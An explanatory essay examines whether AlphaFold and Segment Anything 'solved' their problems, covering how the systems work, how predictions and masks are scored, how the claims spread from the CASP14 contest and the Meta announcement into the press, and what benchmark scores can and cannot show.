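# AlphaFold and Segment Anything as "Solved" Problems: What Benchmark Success Shows and What It Does Not

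## The two tasks, the two systems and how their output is scored

AlphaFold, a family of AI systems from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Segment Anything, a family of AI systems from Meta, marks out objects in images and, in its later versions, in video. People often cite both as examples of AI solving a long-standing problem. How much that claim means depends on each system's inputs and outputs, and on how researchers score those outputs against a reference.

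### Proteins and their structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty standard kinds. A cell links them together in an order, called the sequence, that a gene specifies. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Most chains fold into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as which molecules it binds or which reactions it speeds up. Predicting the shape from the sequence is one part of the protein folding problem.

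Known protein sequences far outnumber known structures, because researchers can translate sequences directly from genomes, while determining a single structure can take months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports around 100,000 unique proteins with a known structure, compared with billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reports that experimental structures covered only 17% of all residues in human proteins.

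Laboratories determine protein structures in three main ways, and RCSB PDB, the American arm of the field's public archive, describes the strengths of each in its guide *Methods for Determining Structure*. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and use the pattern of scattered spots to map where the electrons are. They then fit atoms into the map. The method can locate every atom, but it needs many molecules lined up identically, so flexible parts of a protein blur and are often missing from the map. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze many thousands of copies in a thin layer of ice, image them from different directions and combine the images by computer into a three-dimensional map. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy probes a protein with radio waves in a strong magnetic field and shows which atoms are close together.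 It works only for small and medium-sized proteins, but it suits flexible ones, and it usually produces an ensemble of slightly different structures that all agree with the measurements.

The measurements alone are rarely enough to build an atomic model, so researchers add what they already know, such as the sequence and the usual lengths and angles of chemical bonds. RCSB PDB therefore advises readers to be a little critical of any entry. Because the reference structure contains errors of its own, even an excellent prediction can agree with it only up to a limit, called the experimental ceiling.

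Laboratories deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the single global archive, which dates from 1971 and is free to use. It holds more than 250,000 experimental structures, according to Rose, Brown and colleagues (2026) in *RCSB protein data Bank*. Most came from crystallography, but electron microscopy has since overtaken it among new entries. Crystallography accounted for 53.1% of deposits in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, but in the first quarter of 2026 RCSB PDB counted 54.5% from electron microscopy and 44.5% from crystallography. AlphaFold's developers trained the system on older PDB entries and tested it on newer ones.

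### How AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 work

AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues described in 2021, is a neural network, a program whose many numerical parameters come from training on examples. Its inputs are a protein's sequence and an alignment of evolutionarily related sequences, which software finds in large databases and stacks so that corresponding residues share a column. AlphaFold 2 can also use a relative's known structure as a template.

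The relatives matter because evolution leaves traces of the fold in their sequences. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain the idea, which long predates AlphaFold, in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across many related proteins, the residues at those positions are probably in contact. Enough probable contacts determine the overall shape.

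The first stage of AlphaFold 2, the Evoformer, extracts this information in 48 successive blocks. It maintains two tables, one for the alignment and one with a cell for every pair of residues, and each block uses each table to update the other. If residue A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network revises the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles the pair forms with a third residue.

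The second stage, the structure module, turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats every residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. They all start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts and turns them over several rounds. It may break the chain in the process, which lets it repair one part of the structure without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again on its own output, a step that Jumper and colleagues call recycling. Some proteins reach their final form within the first few layers, but for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces through many layers before the structure stabilised.

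The developers trained the network on PDB structures released up to the end of April 2018. They then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the PDB. They describe the resulting system as producing the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. It does not simulate the chain as it folds. Its accuracy also depends on how many related sequences the alignment contains, dropping substantially below about 30 and improving little beyond about 100.

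Proteins rarely work alone. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that also accepts DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including drugs, and predicts the whole complex at once. Researchers call such systems co-folding models. AlphaFold 3 replaces the Evoformer with a simpler block, the Pairformer. It also relies less on the alignment, which it condenses into the pair table in a few steps that take little compute and then discards.

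The larger change is that AlphaFold 3 generates coordinates by diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the originals. It learns the fine detail of chemical bonds from light noise and the overall arrangement from heavy noise. To make a prediction, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Because the procedure works on atoms, it needs no special rules for each type of molecule. However, it can generate crisp, plausible structure in regions that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by adding to the training data predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, which show such regions as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 still predicts static structures like those in the PDB, and repeated runs do not reproduce the range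 of shapes a molecule takes in solution.

### Scoring a predicted structure

The oldest way to compare two structures is the root mean square deviation, or RMSD. Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as possible and measures the distance d between each pair of matching atoms, usually one carbon atom per residue, in ångströms (Å; one ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Then

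RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n].

One badly placed residue can make a good model look poor when it is scored by RMSD. For example, a fragment of ten residues might have six that lie 0.5 Å from their true positions, two 1.5 Å away, one 3 Å away, and one, at a loose end of the chain, 20 Å away. The squared distances add up to 415, so the RMSD is √41.5, or about 6.4 Å. Without the loose end, it is 1.3 Å. Jumper and colleagues therefore report RMSD over the best-fitting 95% of residues. This guards against artefacts in the crystal structure, though they acknowledge that the excluded 5% sometimes contains real modelling errors.

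GDT_TS, the global distance test total score, avoids the problem by counting residues instead of averaging distances. It is the mean of four percentages, the shares of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

In the ten-residue fragment the shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%, so the score is 80. The stray residue lowers the score by ten points at most, and would lower it by the same amount if it lay 40 Å away. In practice the software searches for the superposition that brings the most residues within each cutoff. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to judge the 2020 round of CASP, the field's blind prediction contest, give a rough guide to the scores. A score near 20 means a largely random model, and one near 50 means the overall topology is right. Above 80 the details are increasingly correct, and above 95 a model is as accurate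 as one built from experimental data. All of this assumes that the experimental structure is close to the real one, but experimental error sometimes makes that assumption false, according to *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve*.

RMSD and GDT_TS require an experimental structure, which AlphaFold's users usually do not have. For them, AlphaFold supplies its own estimate of accuracy, the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The underlying test, lDDT, measures how well the predicted structure preserves the distances between a residue and its neighbours within 15 Å in the experimental structure. It averages the percentages of those distances preserved to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If a residue has ten such neighbours, and the predicted structure preserves five, seven, nine and ten of the distances at the four tolerances, the residue's lDDT is the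 average of 50, 70, 90 and 100, or 77.5. AlphaFold predicts this score without access to the experimental structure. A pLDDT of 78 for this residue would be nearly perfect, while 95 would be overconfident.

AlphaFold's pictures colour the structure by pLDDT, in bands that change at 50, 70 and 90. Scores under 50 tend to mark disordered regions, as *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains, and the coordinates there are not reliable. pLDDT is an informative but imperfect forecast of the measured score. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the two across 10,795 chains newer than the training data. pLDDT is also a local measure, so two halves of a protein can each score well while the angle between them is wrong.

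### Image segmentation and the Segment Anything models

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and segmentation sorts the pixels into regions. The set of pixels that belong to a single object is called its mask. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a category, so all the sheep in a photograph form one region. Instance segmentation draws a separate mask for each sheep. In interactive segmentation, a person clicks on an object, checks the resulting mask, and clicks again on any areas it missed or wrongly included.

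*Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more general task, promptable segmentation. Given a visual prompt (a click, a box or a rough mask), the model must return a reasonable mask for at least one object that the prompt could refer to. An interactive system only has to produce a good mask after enough clicks, but here the first mask must be usable, so other programs can supply the prompts. For example, a detector that draws boxes around cats can pass them to the model and get a mask for each cat. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) does not name the objects it masks.

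SAM has three parts. The image encoder, a large network, runs once per image and converts it into a grid of numerical features. The prompt encoder converts clicks, boxes or masks into the same kind of representation. The mask decoder, a small network, combines the two and computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. Because the image encoder does not have to run again, each new prompt takes only about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

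A click is often ambiguous. For example, a click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it. A model with a single output would average these candidates into a mask that fits neither. SAM therefore produces three masks, each with a confidence score. Kirillov and colleagues found that three were enough for most nested cases of whole, part and subpart. During training, only the best of the three masks counts toward the mask loss.

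*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the task to video and treats a still image as a video of one frame. The model follows the chosen object and produces a mask for each frame. It keeps a memory of recent frames and of frames on which the user gave a prompt, up to a fixed number, and combines this memory with the features of the current frame before decoding. It also estimates whether the object is visible, because objects in videos can pass behind others. If the model loses track, the user can correct it on any frame. In one of the developers' examples, a single click recovers a tongue that the model had lost, whereas a tracker without such a memory would need several clicks to define it again.

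*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced concept prompts, which consist of a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", example boxes, or both. The model must find every matching object. Given a box around one dog, SAM 3 must find all the dogs in the picture, whereas SAM and SAM 2 had to segment only that dog. A detector finds the objects, and a tracker in the style of SAM 2 follows them through a video. A separate component estimates how likely the concept is to occur anywhere in the image, and the model multiplies each candidate's score by this estimate. Concept prompts also make new errors possible, because the model can overlook a matching object or mark one that does not match, even if its outlines are precise.

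### Scoring a mask

The usual score for a single mask is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the predicted and reference masks share divided by the number in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks.

Even when a model has found the right object, the same small error at the edge lowers IoU more for a thin object than for a wide one, because a larger share of its pixels lie near the edge. If the predicted mask for a square object 100 pixels on each side is the right size but sits one pixel too far to the left, the predicted and true masks share 9,900 pixels and together cover 10,100, so the IoU is 0.98. With the same shift, the masks for a pole 100 pixels tall and 4 wide share 300 pixels and cover 500, so the IoU is 0.60. For a wire 2 pixels wide, it is 0.33.

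*Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect with human annotators. Two people independently outlined a refrigerator and a small wing, and their outlines differed by similar distances on both objects. Their IoU was 0.97 for the refrigerator but 0.81 for the wing. A model that scored 0.81 on the wing would therefore agree with one annotator as well as the other annotator did. IoU also penalizes errors on large objects too lightly, and a blobby outline of a horse still scored 0.89. The paper proposes an alternative measure that counts only pixels near the outlines. Its scores for the two objects are much closer, at 0.87 for the refrigerator and 0.81 for the wing.

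### Where the tasks differ

A folded protein's shape exists independently of any question about it, and a laboratory can measure it. The measurement has errors, and a single set of coordinates simplifies the shape of a flexible protein, as the NMR ensembles show. Still, better data could in principle settle a dispute over where an atom sits.

Whether the click on the shirt meant the shirt or the person depends on what the user wants, so better data about the photograph would not settle it. Once the user has decided, most of the outline is a matter of fact, except where edges are blurred or hidden. Words are even more ambiguous than clicks, and Carion and colleagues call their own task "intrinsically ambiguous". A "mouse" may be an animal or a computer accessory, people disagree about which rooms are "cozy", and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. For part of their benchmark, they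 asked three annotators to mark each phrase independently, and they score a prediction against whichever of the three answers it matches best. If one annotator includes the mirror's frame and another leaves it out, a model can earn full marks either way.

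## What was called solved, by whom, and how it was reported

AlphaFold's reputation for having solved a problem dates from 30 November 2020, when the organisers of CASP14 announced its results. CASP14 was the fourteenth round of CASP, a blind contest in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. AlphaFold 2 beat the other entrants by a wide margin. It scored above 90 on GDT_TS for about two thirds of the targets, a level at which the remaining differences between prediction and experiment may come from experimental error. The organisers, DeepMind and much of the press called this a solution, but they did not all mean the same problem, and much of the later argument comes from that difference.

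### From the contest to the headlines

The organisers gave their most carefully worded assessment a year after the round, in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). They called the results "a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins". They used "the classical problem" to mean computing an accurate model of a single protein from its amino acid sequence. They explained that the restriction to single proteins matters because most biology involves proteins interacting with other molecules. Entrants had made little progress on complexes of several proteins since the previous round.

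Whether a problem counts as solved also depends on the threshold. In the 2018 round, the best models scored around 60 on even the hardest targets, which is usually enough for the overall fold to be right. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that, by that standard, the problem "as classically defined" already had a solution for most targets two years before AlphaFold 2. The 2020 solution met a stricter standard, accuracy comparable to that of an experiment.

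On the day itself, CASP's organisers issued a press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Its title and opening omitted the restriction to single proteins. Further down, Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, said the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins". A note to editors added that the targets were single proteins or domains (compact units within a protein), not complexes.

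John Moult, who co-founded and chairs CASP, told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved." The news report also appeared in Scientific American as *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. Moult was more definite in his concluding remarks at the conference, where, according to Lupas and colleagues, he stated that the structure prediction problem was now solved for single protein chains.

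DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), had the subtitle "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". DeepMind credited this verdict to CASP's organisers but omitted the words "for single proteins". It defined the protein folding problem as working out what shapes proteins fold into, but illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle about how they reach those shapes. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal noted that a typical protein has so many possible shapes, 10³⁰⁰ by his estimate, that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet some proteins fold within milliseconds. AlphaFold predicts only the shape, not how the protein reaches it. Near the end, DeepMind listed what it still had to learn, including how proteins form complexes and interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

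News organisations shortened the claim further. BBC News' *One of biology's biggest mysteries 'largely solved' by AI* kept "largely" in the headline but dropped it from the first sentence, and mentioned single proteins only in a closing quotation from Kryshtafovych. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) included the two-thirds figure but not the limit to single proteins. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, wrote in *Artificial intelligence solves 50-year-old biology mystery* that DeepMind had "teamed up" with CASP to find the solution. This presented the judges as partners, although much of the claim's credibility came from their independence.

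In the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student who attended the conference recalled the assessors declaring that AlphaFold 2 had met a challenge open for 50 years, so journalists did not invent the claim. Most of the limits the press omitted were already missing from CASP's own title.

Some later writers also changed what was claimed. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* credits AlphaFold with predicting structures "with 92.4% accuracy". That number is AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS at CASP14, which means that half of its predictions scored at least 92.4, not that it gets 92.4% of proteins right. In a caption, Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) credits artificial intelligence with recently solving the question of how a chain folds correctly into its shape. This changes the claim from predicting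 a structure to explaining a process.

### Three questions under one name

It is easy to confuse one claim with another because biologists use "protein folding problem" for three questions. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (2025) credits this three-part formulation to the biophysicist Ken Dill and his coworkers.

One question is what forces determine a protein's fold. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment behind this question. About sixty years earlier, Edgar Haber and Christian Anfinsen had shown that ribonuclease, a purified enzyme, could refold in salty water without any other part of the cell. The protein's sequence therefore had to contain the information that determines its structure. A full answer to the question would explain how the attractions and repulsions between atoms, and the surrounding water, make one shape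 more stable than the alternatives.

How a chain folds so fast is a separate question. McDonough (2024), in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*, reports an estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids might need 10⁵² years to find its most stable shape by random sampling, while many real proteins fold within a thousandth of a second. Levinthal concluded that the chain does not search at random. An answer would describe the route the chain takes to its folded shape.

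The remaining question is how to predict the final structure from the sequence, which requires neither a theory of the forces nor a description of the folding route. Chen and colleagues compare AlphaFold's approach to skipping to the last scene of a film, which reveals how the story ends but not why. AlphaFold learned from finished structures in the PDB, which don't show how the chains folded. In principle, physicists could also understand the forces well and still find the calculation too slow to predict the structure of a large protein.

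The two sides use nearly the same phrase for different problems. CASP's organisers call prediction the "classical" protein folding problem. For Chen and colleagues, the "classic" problem is how physical chemistry selects the right structure, and they write that AI has solved the prediction part "at least in part". The two groups can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the classical problem has been solved.

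### The objections

Some critics disputed even the narrower claim that prediction was solved. Within days, the structural biologist Stephen Curry argued on the blog network Occam's Typewriter (2020) that AlphaFold 2 was a very significant advance but had not solved protein folding. He noted that only two thirds of its predictions matched experiment, and that DeepMind could not know which ones until the experimental structures were available.

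Curry withdrew the satnav joke on 12 December because a prediction's GDT_TS broadly tracks how close it is to the experimental structure. This does not really answer his objection, because calculating GDT_TS requires the experimental structure. AlphaFold's own confidence estimate, pLDDT, answers it better, but only partly, because it tracks measured accuracy imperfectly.

Curry's other main objection was that the predictions were not precise enough for some uses. The average error was 1.6 Å, roughly the length of a chemical bond, but he thought reliable work on protein chemistry or drug design needed atomic positions to within about 0.3 Å. In *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020), the crystallographer John Helliwell distinguished the fold, which is the path of the backbone, from the structure, which includes the position of every atom. A protein's function depends on the detailed structure, but GDT_TS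 uses only one atom per residue. Helliwell therefore wanted someone to test CASP's statement about experimental error case by case and atom by atom.

Helliwell returned to the question in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues* (2022), after other critics had argued that AlphaFold's best predictions were only about as accurate as experimental structures at 4 Å resolution, which is coarse. He took AlphaFold's prediction for the human form of an enzyme whose sheep form he had studied as a doctoral student. He fitted it to X-ray data from the sheep enzyme at 2 Å resolution and let standard software adjust the atoms. The remaining mismatch with the data was 21%, which is typical at that resolution. He had already estimated that such a prediction would have saved him about a year of his doctorate.

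This is good evidence that the prediction was a useful starting point, but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because the software moved the atoms to fit the data before Helliwell measured the mismatch. The test also wasn't blind, since crystallographers had published the sheep structure in 1995, long before AlphaFold was trained.

Other objections concern proteins and behaviour that the result did not cover. Curry pointed to protein complexes and folds that are rare among known structures. Lane argues in *Protein structure prediction has reached the single-structure frontier* that AlphaFold 2 and similar systems are limited because they predict one structure, while a protein has a distribution of structures. This objection is strongest for regions that have no fixed shape.

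A deeper objection is that AlphaFold does not explain folding. Chemistry World's *Has the protein folding problem been solved?* argued that the challenge since Anfinsen had been to find the rules of folding and predict the path. AlphaFold finds correlations between sequences and structures, so in the columnist's view it evades the problem instead of solving it, though the columnist allowed that this hardly matters for practical purposes. A second column in the magazine, *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, agreed that there had been no sudden leap in understanding why proteins fold as they do. But it added that anyone who had waited for such an understanding would be waiting for many more years, which is a reason to value prediction even if it does not explain folding.

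Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance* made the same distinction between predicting a protein's structure and explaining how the protein reaches it. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, so it had an interest in stressing what remained to be done. The post also recalled that many people had claimed to solve protein folding before. After one impressive talk, a colleague of the writer congratulated the speaker on solving the problem, then pointed to another scientist who had "solved it at least three times".

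Lupas and colleagues considered the objection that a solution requires understanding and dismissed it as a matter of semantics. They judged the problem solved for most proteins, provided that the program has access to the sequence and structure databases and the protein is folded. They also wrote that a sequence determines much more than a static structure, including the folding path and how the protein responds to its partners. They called AlphaFold 2 a first step toward solving that wider problem.

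### The case for calling it a solution

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, made the most careful case for the word "solved" in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). He had competed in the field and acknowledged that AlphaFold 2 had made parts of his research programme obsolete.

He began by separating five tasks that people lump together as protein folding: predicting the structure of a single domain, the structure of a whole protein, the structure of a complex, a protein's main alternative shapes, and the process by which it folds. His claim covered only the structure of a whole protein. He said that, given a list of related sequences, AlphaFold 2 could predict the most stable structure of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time. By "ordinary" he meant proteins that take their shape without a metal ion, another helper molecule, or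 a partner protein.

AlQuraishi then distinguished scientific problems from engineering problems. Engineering can be extremely hard and expensive, but experts know what needs to be done. In a scientific problem, nobody knows the whole route to a solution, so nobody can tell whether it will take a year or a century. His own forecasts illustrated this uncertainty. In 2018 he had expected a median backbone error of about 4 Å by 2022 and 1.6 Å only at the end of the decade, but DeepMind reached 1.6 Å in 2020. He argued that once DeepMind had shown a solution was possible, complexes and most other remaining cases became engineering problems, except for the process of folding and possibly alternative shapes. He added that if a method had to handle every corner case, the word "solution" could never be used for this problem.

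The claim about single chains is well supported by the results of CASP14, a blind contest. Those results provide little evidence for the forecast that the rest is engineering, because AlphaFold 2 predicted only individual chains there, and the groups that did model complexes had made modest gains. AlQuraishi himself thought that some of these cases might take more effort than the original problem, and half wished that neither he nor anyone else had used the word "solution".

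Four years later he was more reserved but did not withdraw the claim. He told McDonough that AlphaFold was the best example of what AI can do in science, but it had dealt with "a sliver of a much bigger problem". He also worried that scientists were getting practical benefits from such systems without understanding more.

### What Meta and others claimed for Segment Anything

Kirillov and colleagues reported that the Segment Anything Model (SAM) had strong zero-shot performance, meaning that it did well on datasets without further training on them. Meta AI went further in its announcement of 5 April 2023, stating that SAM could generate "masks for any object in any image or any video", including kinds of object and image absent from its training. The company said users could apply it "out of the box" to underwater photographs or to cells under a microscope.

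The statement is true almost by design if "any" means only that SAM returns some mask for whatever a user clicks on. If it also means that the mask will be good, the claim is very strong, and a single kind of image on which the model regularly fails would refute it. Meta AI also predicted, more specifically, that practitioners would "by and large" no longer need to collect their own segmentation data and fine-tune a model (train it further for their own task). Independent researchers can test that prediction on their own images.

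The most quoted comparison came from Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, who posted on the day Meta released Segment Anything that he believed it was "one of the 'GPT-3 moments' in computer vision". The Decoder dropped "one of" in its headline, *Metas "Segment Anything" is the GPT-3 moment for computer vision*. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could attempt many tasks from a prompt with little or no further training, so the comparison suggests that image segmentation now had a similarly general-purpose model. It does not suggest that work on segmentation was finished, since many better language models followed GPT-3. Fan's examples of unfamiliar scenes, underwater and microscopy images, were the ones in Meta's announcement.

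Neither Meta nor Fan called segmentation solved. Meta AI's announcement used the phrase "solving segmentation in the real world" to describe a goal that requires the ability to offer several masks for an ambiguous click. AlphaFold's claim started from a stronger position because the organisers of an independent contest, with decades of results to compare, used the word "solution" about a task they had defined. The case for SAM began with its developers' own tests and the enthusiasm of a researcher elsewhere.

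### Five meanings of "solved"

These statements use, or could easily be taken to use, "solved" in five different senses.

- **The benchmark is saturated.** The best systems score near the ceiling, and the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. CASP14 did not meet this condition even as its organisers announced a solution, because AlphaFold 2 still stood far above its rivals.
- **The defined task is done to the limit of measurement.** Predictions agree with the reference about as well as the error in the reference allows. CASP's organisers claimed this for single proteins, on about two thirds of the targets. For a mask, the corresponding limit is how closely two careful annotators agree.
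- **The task is done for every case its name covers.** "Protein structure" covers complexes, flexible proteins and proteins with bound metals, and "anything" covers every object in every kind of image. Curry held AlphaFold to this standard, which AlQuraishi rejected as impossible to meet.
- **The underlying question is explained.** For proteins this means knowing the forces and the route of folding, as Chen and colleagues require. Meta's statement that SAM "has learned a general notion of what objects are" may sound similar, but it describes an ability of the model and gives people no account of what makes something an object.
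- **The field has nothing left to do.** This is the boldest meaning, and one that headlines can suggest without anyone having argued for it.

A system can meet one of these meanings of "solved" without meeting the others. It might saturate a benchmark of easy cases but fail on hard ones, or match experiment on nearly every protein without explaining any of them. AlQuraishi combined two of the meanings. He held that AlphaFold 2 had done a defined task well enough to count as a solution, and he predicted that known methods would extend it to most of the cases the problem's name covers.

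Scientists continued to use "solved" in more than one of these senses. *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* (Agard, Bowman and colleagues, 2022) declares that problem solved and credits AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold, a similar system from the University of Washington. It specifies which problem was solved and describes proteins without a fixed shape as a new frontier. *Structural biology is solved* (2022), BioXFEL's notice of an article by Abbas Ourmazd, Keith Moffat and Eaton Lattman, has a title that suggests an entire field is finished. The full title continues "now what?", and the article proposes that structural biologists turn to reading a protein's mechanism and function directly from its sequence. Helliwell still objected to the title, and quoted the article's own view that the full impact of structural biology was yet to come.

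More recent reviews still differ over what the protein folding problem includes. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (2025) treats the link between sequence and structure as only part of it. By contrast, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (2026) states that AlphaFold "has addressed the problem of protein folding", then discusses AlphaFold's limits. For example, AlphaFold accurately predicts the closed form of the enzyme adenylate kinase but misses the open form, which the enzyme also needs to function.

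The name Segment Anything stayed the same as the task expanded from visual prompts in 2023 to concept prompts in 2025. Success at outlining one chosen object would not show that the later model can find every object that matches a phrase.

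## What a benchmark score can and cannot support

A benchmark score describes how particular systems did on a fixed set of cases under one scoring rule, whereas "solved" describes an ability that usually covers cases nobody has tested. Kearns observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025) that AI researchers often report the score as if it were the ability, for example by treating a good result on a set of mathematics problems as a general talent for mathematics. Branford and Kraft note in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that engineers, buyers, regulators and journalists all rely on scores, often in conditions very different from those in which researchers produced them. AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14, for example, was later misreported as an accuracy rate.

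Scores alone can show that a benchmark is saturated, which is the most modest of the five meanings of "solved". To conclude that a system does a task as well as anyone can measure, or does it for every case the task's name covers, one has to take four steps, each with its own evidence:

1. The score is reliable. Repeated runs, an estimate of chance variation and a check of the reference answers should show that a repeat of the test would give about the same number.
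2. The test measures the intended ability, a property called construct validity. This needs a clear definition of the ability, an argument that links the test to it, and a search for other ways of scoring well.
3. The cases represent those of interest. Someone has to describe the full range of cases and show that the sample covers it.
4. The result holds when conditions change. Only tests with new material, different settings or different tools can show this.

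Several recent studies examine these steps for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of their reasoning also applies to proteins and images, though their percentages do not.

### Ties at the top

Small differences between the best systems may be noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still score higher. The definition does not depend on human performance, because models can exceed the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

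To grade benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues use an index that runs from 0 to 1. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, written as fractions, on a test with n items. The index compares the gap between the two scores with its standard error (SE), which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance:

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

When the gap between the best and fifth-best models is small relative to the standard error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. An index of 0.7 or more means high saturation, and 0.9 or more means very high saturation. Suppose the best model answers 90% of 10,000 questions correctly and the fifth best answers 88%. The standard error is 4.4 percentage points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, so the benchmark is highly saturated.

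Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share with at least high saturation rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to tell whether it helps. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes test size.

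The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. A textbook standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. In the example above, the textbook version gives a standard error of 0.44 points and an index of practically zero, so the two scores would count as clearly different. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this version on their data, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although most of the rest moved only to a neighbouring band. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

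The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, without testing whether a higher score is possible. If the top five models on the 10,000-question test scored between 29% and 30%, the index would be 0.98, even though every model failed about seven questions in ten. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against taking such a cluster of scores as evidence that a task is solved.

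### When the reference sets the limit

Differences between experiments also limit what a score can show for proteins. Suppose two laboratories independently determine the structure of the same protein, and their results agree at a GDT_TS of about 93. A program that scores 92 against the first laboratory's structure already agrees with it about as well as the second experiment does. If the next version scores 95, the gain doesn't establish progress, because the same score could result from a prediction closer to the protein's real shape or from one that matches a quirk of the first laboratory's sample, such as a loop that the crystal pushed out of place.

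A score of 95 would not prove that something had gone wrong either. If two repeat experiments each err independently by 0.5 Å, their structures will differ by about 0.7 Å, while a perfect prediction would differ from each by only 0.5 Å. Agreement between repeat experiments therefore gives a rough and slightly low estimate of the experimental ceiling.

The figure of 93 is hypothetical, and the measured agreement between crystal structures is higher. Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, compared structures of the same protein from crystals in which the molecules pack together differently. All of them matched with scores above 95, and most averaged around 99. But the comparison left out segments that had moved dramatically between crystals, where the largest disagreements would be. The paper also estimated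 how much a model's score varies as the target protein naturally fluctuates. The standard deviation was at most 0.3 points for X-ray structures and 1.23 for NMR structures. A three-point gain on a rigid, well-measured crystal structure would therefore far exceed this noise, but it might mean little on a flexible protein.

One way past the ceiling is to compare predictions with the raw measurements instead of the finished structure. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports this test on three targets from CASP14. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's models fitted the NMR data as well as or better than the laboratories' own structures did. For the third, a protein that changes shape extensively, the laboratory's structure fitted better. GDT_TS would have counted every difference from the reference structure as AlphaFold's error.

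A flat score near the ceiling is equally hard to interpret. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) attribute the lack of progress on single proteins in the latest CASP round to experimental uncertainty rather than weak methods. Similarly, in image segmentation, once a model agrees with one annotator about as well as a second annotator does, a further rise in IoU may only mean that its outlines match the first annotator's habits more closely.

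### What the test measures

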